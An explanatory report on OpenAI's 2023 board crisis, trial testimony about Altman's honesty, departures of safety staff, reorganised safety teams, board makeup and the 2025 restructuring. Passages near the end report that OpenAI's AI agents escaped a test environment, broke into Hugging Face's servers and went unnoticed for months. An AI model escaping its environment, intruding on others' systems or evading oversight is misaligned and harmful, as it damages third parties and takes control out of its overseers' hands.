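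Sutskever had changed his mind about the consequences of acting on his doubts about Altman's honesty, so his reversal is poor evidence that he no longer had those doubts. He denied that he had been worried about losing his own equity. He called the process "rushed" and attributed that to the board's inexperience.

After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024, so outsiders can't judge the evidence behind them. The firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, rather than concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. That explanation is consistent with Toner's and with the first page of Sutskever's memo, where the complaint is also about honesty. The firm also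 found that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him.

### Did Altman mislead Murati about a safety review?

One of Sutskever's allegations in the memo was that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, thought about sending GPT-4 Turbo to the deployment safety board. This internal board reviews a model's risks before release. GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4.

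All the screenshots in this section of the memo came from Murati. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon before sending the memo to the directors. In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the deployment safety board, and he did not know. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he answered that he had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge", and that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was in such matters.

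The admission also applied to other parts of the memo, which had helped to bring down Altman. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, so the directors read it at third hand. Sutskever had not checked with Lightcap either, or with several other people he named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said.

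But Sutskever did not withdraw the accusations. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He also had first-hand knowledge of at least one episode. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

The safety board allegation became stronger in May 2026, when the court played a video deposition from Murati, to whom Altman had made the disputed statement. She testified that Altman had said the legal department had decided the new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She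 had checked with Kwon, and *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (Shopifreaks, 2026), an e-commerce news item, quotes her as saying that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

Murati could testify directly to what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not to what Kwon had told Altman. Altman may have lied, misunderstood Kwon, or heard what he wanted to hear. Murati's conclusion is reasonable, especially because she described a habit. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her testimony that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But her testimony does not establish what he intended, and Sutskever's does not establish whether the model skipped the review.

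Altman testified six days after the court heard Murati, and said he disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told Musk's lawyer. This general denial doesn't explain why his account differed from Kwon's. The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* reports that Taylor, now chair of OpenAI's board, said Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members". But Taylor joined the board only after the dismissal, so he could not speak from experience about how Altman had treated the previous directors or Murati.

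### From the dismissal to the resignations of 2024

Murati testified that Altman had undermined her as chief technology officer and had set executives against one another. This testimony could suggest a reason for the departures of 2024. Dupré wrote that Altman's return "kicked off a domino-like chain of other departures", including Murati's. However, Murati also had to explain things that reflected less well on her, and Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that her evidence mostly confused her own story.

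She had supplied the screenshots for the case against Altman, yet she signed the letter demanding his return. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, she testified that she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive despite her concerns. She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She then worked under him for another ten months. Her bad experiences with Altman may have contributed to her resignation, but they happened before she supported his return.

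Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had left. He replied that he had "a big new vision" and that a new company seemed a better place to pursue it, which matches his 2024 farewell note. He had some reason to be gentle with OpenAI, since he still held a financial interest in it, which had grown in value, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But earlier that day he had confirmed that he had called Altman a habitual liar and wanted him fired. The failed dismissal surely made his position at OpenAI harder, but his sworn answer was about research, and there is no private document from 2024 to check it against.

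The published testimony contains even less about the others. Sutskever had suggested in his memo that the directors talk to McGrew, but he did not know whether they had. Leike's complaint about computing power and the company's priorities is the most specific criticism anyone made on leaving in 2024, but it was not tested at trial. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety, Law360 reported, and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it.

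## What changed in OpenAI's safety staff and governance

Other people who knew the Superalignment team's work have supported Leike's complaint about computing power. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and all of them said the team never received anything close to that amount.

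### The promised fifth

OpenAI divided its computing power among teams every quarter, and teams that needed more before the next quarter could ask for "flex" capacity. Superalignment's regular share was small, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its flex requests. McGrew passed on the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. People on both sides of this dispute left OpenAI in 2024, with McGrew and Murati leaving four months after Leike.

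The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until a large final instalment. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI still had three years to keep its promise in May 2024, but it weakened that defence by closing the team that month.

Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Another said it had existed from the start, which would mean it did not begin as punishment for Sutskever's vote against Altman. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the sources thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to win the argument over computing power. After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

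### Did half of the AGI safety staff leave?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, estimated in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). By AGI safety he meant research on how to keep a future AGI from causing a catastrophe. He had left in April and still had friends on the safety staff, so his numbers seem to rest on personal acquaintance rather than company records.

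The figure of 14 departures is plausible. Goldman named ten people, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, and Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a Superalignment researcher who left in February, bring the count to twelve. The starting figure of 30 is harder to check because it depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. It excludes people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former Superalignment staff were doing similar research on other teams.

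An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about risk, but the spokesperson did not give its own headcount. Kokotajlo suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, but he said he could not speak for all of them. Schulman, for one, had denied leaving over a lack of support.

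### Who led safety work after May 2024

OpenAI has since reorganised its safety work several times. The table tracks the main positions and is based on Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

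| Area | Leaders | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike, to May 2024 | Closed in May 2024 |
| Alignment | Schulman, to August 2024; Mia Glaese by July 2026 | Glaese now runs research and safety together |
| AGI readiness: advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared | Miles Brundage, to October 2024 | Closed when he resigned |
| Mission alignment: promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Joshua Achiam, from September 2024 | Closed in early 2026; seven staff moved |
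| Preparedness: testing for catastrophic risks | Aleksander Mądry, to July 2024; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, to spring 2025; Dylan Scandinaro, February to July 2026 | Disputed |
| Safety systems: safeguards and testing for current models | Lilian Weng, to November 2024; Johannes Heidecke, to July 2026; then Saachi Jain | Reports to Glaese |

Not all of these people left in protest, and some stayed at OpenAI in other roles. Mądry moved to research on AI reasoning, and Candela became what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team. Brundage left, writing that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and gave limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons.

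Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. He left in July 2026, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also said that safety staff should influence decisions about models earlier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Achiam resigned the same week. Gizmodo joked about the high turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

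Weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. The Next Web noted that in both accounts senior staff divide the work by subject, so the disagreement is partly about wording. Dividing the work this way can put risk analysis closer to the engineers who need it, but it also makes it harder to identify one team that should have raised an alarm. The timing was poor because OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

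OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, was also connected to that incident. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the firings on 2 October, a week before OpenAI defended them publicly. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers said in a joint letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

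OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair. The three may have broken a rule and also told an evaluator something it needed to know.

### Turnover in the rest of the company

Most of OpenAI's staff stayed in 2024. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* reports that only 41 of the 702 people who signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, or 6 per cent, had changed employer by September 2024. The figure comes from the firm Live Data Technologies, which compared the names with LinkedIn profiles and other public records.

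People are slow to update their profiles, so the true figure was probably higher. The sample also leaves out employees who did not sign, some of whom may have been the least happy with Altman. But even if every non-signer among OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had left, the departure rate would have been about 14 per cent, far below the 47 per cent implied by Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI safety staff.

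Later figures are less favorable to OpenAI. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database of 650 million professionals, compared how well AI laboratories keep their staff. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the firm measured the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. Fortune (2026) published figures for 2025 and 2026 from the data firm Zeki on how many researchers and advanced engineers each laboratory hired for every one who left.

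| Source | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood News | Letter signers who had left after ten months, September 2024 | 6% | – | – |
| SignalFire | Recent hires still employed after two years, 2025 report | 67% | 80% | 78% |
| Zeki, in Fortune | Hires per departure | 5.7 (2025) | 22 (2025) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

SignalFire's two-year retention rate of 67 per cent means OpenAI lost roughly 18 per cent of these recruits a year, compared with 11 per cent at Anthropic. Meta's rate was 64 per cent, so OpenAI was not unusual among large technology companies. Zeki's ratio does not measure retention, because a laboratory that is hiring quickly will score well even if many people leave. DeepMind's figure is also from a later period than the other two.

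Fortune (2025) reported that SignalFire also found engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. The ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1, so Anthropic was attracting people from its rivals generally, and OpenAI was not the worst affected.

OpenAI's early loss of founders looks more like xAI's than Anthropic's. Five of OpenAI's eleven founders remained after three years, and the same five remained after five years. Elon Musk's xAI began with twelve founders in 2023, and at least six had left by February 2026, with more following in March. Anthropic's founders, usually counted as seven, were all still there in early 2026, five years after they started it. Most of them had worked together at OpenAI, which may be why they have stayed together.

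### Growth, offers and ordinary turnover

OpenAI grew from about 770 employees to 1,700 in the ten months after the crisis, and to about 4,500 in 2026. Growth on that scale changes senior jobs, and some people who enjoyed working in a small laboratory will not enjoy managing a large company. This helps explain why business executives left as well as researchers. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* counted 14 senior departures in 2026 by the start of September, using Business Insider's tally and adding one. Brockman replied that people scrutinise every departure from OpenAI unusually closely. He has a point, but 14 in eight months is still a lot.

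Large pay offers are a weaker explanation for the safety exits. Leike, Schulman and several of the researchers Goldman named went to Anthropic, where Amodei has been unwilling to match the largest pay packages in the industry. Anthropic's shares could still have attracted them, as could its better-staffed alignment teams. Safety researchers leave other companies too. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter in February 2026, in the same week that senior people left OpenAI and xAI.

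All of these pressures also affected other staff, but in 2024 safety staff left at several times the rate of their colleagues, so something about their position must have mattered. The obvious candidates are the closure of their main team and the earlier dispute over resources. The numbers are small, though. If five of the fourteen who left had stayed, Kokotajlo's figure would have been 30 per cent.

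### Who sits on the board

Three directors left the nonprofit board in 2023, before the crisis began: the investor Reid Hoffman, Musk's go-between Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. In the table, independent directors are people who did not work for OpenAI.

| Date | Founders | Independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner |
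| End of November 2023 | None | Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers, D'Angelo |
| March 2024 | Altman | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |
| OpenAI Foundation, early 2026 | Altman | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Seligman |

By this definition the board became more independent, since the founders' share of seats fell from half to one in eight. But directors who aren't on the payroll may still be unwilling to oppose the chief executive. D'Angelo is the only director left from the group that dismissed Altman. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is the only one of the eight who does AI research for a living.

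### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024, less than two weeks after it closed the Superalignment team. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety procedures. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described Altman as the committee's leader. The other members were three directors (Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman) and five senior employees. IT Brew criticized this makeup in *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024).

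That September, Altman and the employees left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and it gained the power to delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. These changes addressed much of the earlier criticism. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI employees, which Sandhini Agarwal led in 2025, judges whether the precautions for each model are sufficient. OpenAI's April 2025 description of the group did not name its members.

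### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In an open letter described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the conversion. OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025, and the two attorneys general accepted a revised restructuring plan on 28 October.

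Alongside the foundation's 26 per cent of the corporation, Microsoft got 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation's stake has since fallen to about 22.5 per cent, but its control comes from its right to choose the directors and does not depend on the size of its stake. The attorneys general attached conditions:

- On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.
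- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can demand precautions or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Kolter can attend meetings of the corporation's board but can't be one of its directors.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

California also obtained a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state. These conditions give the committee more formal power than any safety body at OpenAI had in 2023. The main weakness is that the foundation is supposed to supervise the corporation, but as of April 2026, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board.

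### What the exits could have caused

Control of the board changed in November 2023, at least six months before Sutskever, Schulman and Murati left, so their departures cannot have caused that change. The change more likely led to Sutskever's departure, since he lost his board seat and his influence when he lost the fight for control.

Their exits could have made later changes easier. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team after both of its leaders had left, and the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Schulman and Weng were also among the five employees on the first Safety and Security Committee. By April 2025, according to Obsolete, only two of the five, security head Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, still had similar jobs at OpenAI.

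The link between the departures and the restructuring is weaker. Schulman and Murati never had a vote on the board, and Sutskever had lost his. Altman was already planning to loosen the nonprofit's control when Murati resigned, as Hetzner reported the next day. Investors were also pressing for a restructuring, and those who put in $6.6 billion that October could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete it within two years. Had they stayed, senior dissenters might have organised resistance from inside, as the staff had done for Altman in 2023. However, former employees were freer to object in public, and their campaign preceded OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in charge. The departures may therefore have helped opponents of the restructuring as much as they helped Altman.

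### Has safety oversight grown?

OpenAI argues that it has built formal safeguards that do not depend on particular people. In June 2024 it pointed to its safety record, an anonymous "integrity hotline" and the new committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It could now add the committee's power to stop a release and the conditions set by the attorneys general. In August 2026 it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what OpenAI called a critical threshold.

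Critics reply that OpenAI's practice has been weaker than its rules. Sources told Fortune (2024) that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. That was before the committee existed, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing times from months to days. OpenAI called that description unfair. The same month, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model, or one of the most advanced. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the revised Preparedness Framework but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained for dangerous tasks.

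In June 2025 two watchdog groups collected many such complaints in "The OpenAI Files", which Fortune (2025) covered. Much of the collection repeats existing evidence because it relies on court documents, press reports and insiders' accounts.

OpenAI has repeatedly closed or reorganised the teams that do the safety work, as critics say, though its board committee has become stronger, as the company says. The committee's part-time directors still depend on employees to find and report problems. The Hugging Face break-in is the most serious evidence against this system because, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents had been out of control for months before anyone noticed. The best evidence in the system's favour is the August slowdown, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee, the Preparedness staff or Altman decided on it.
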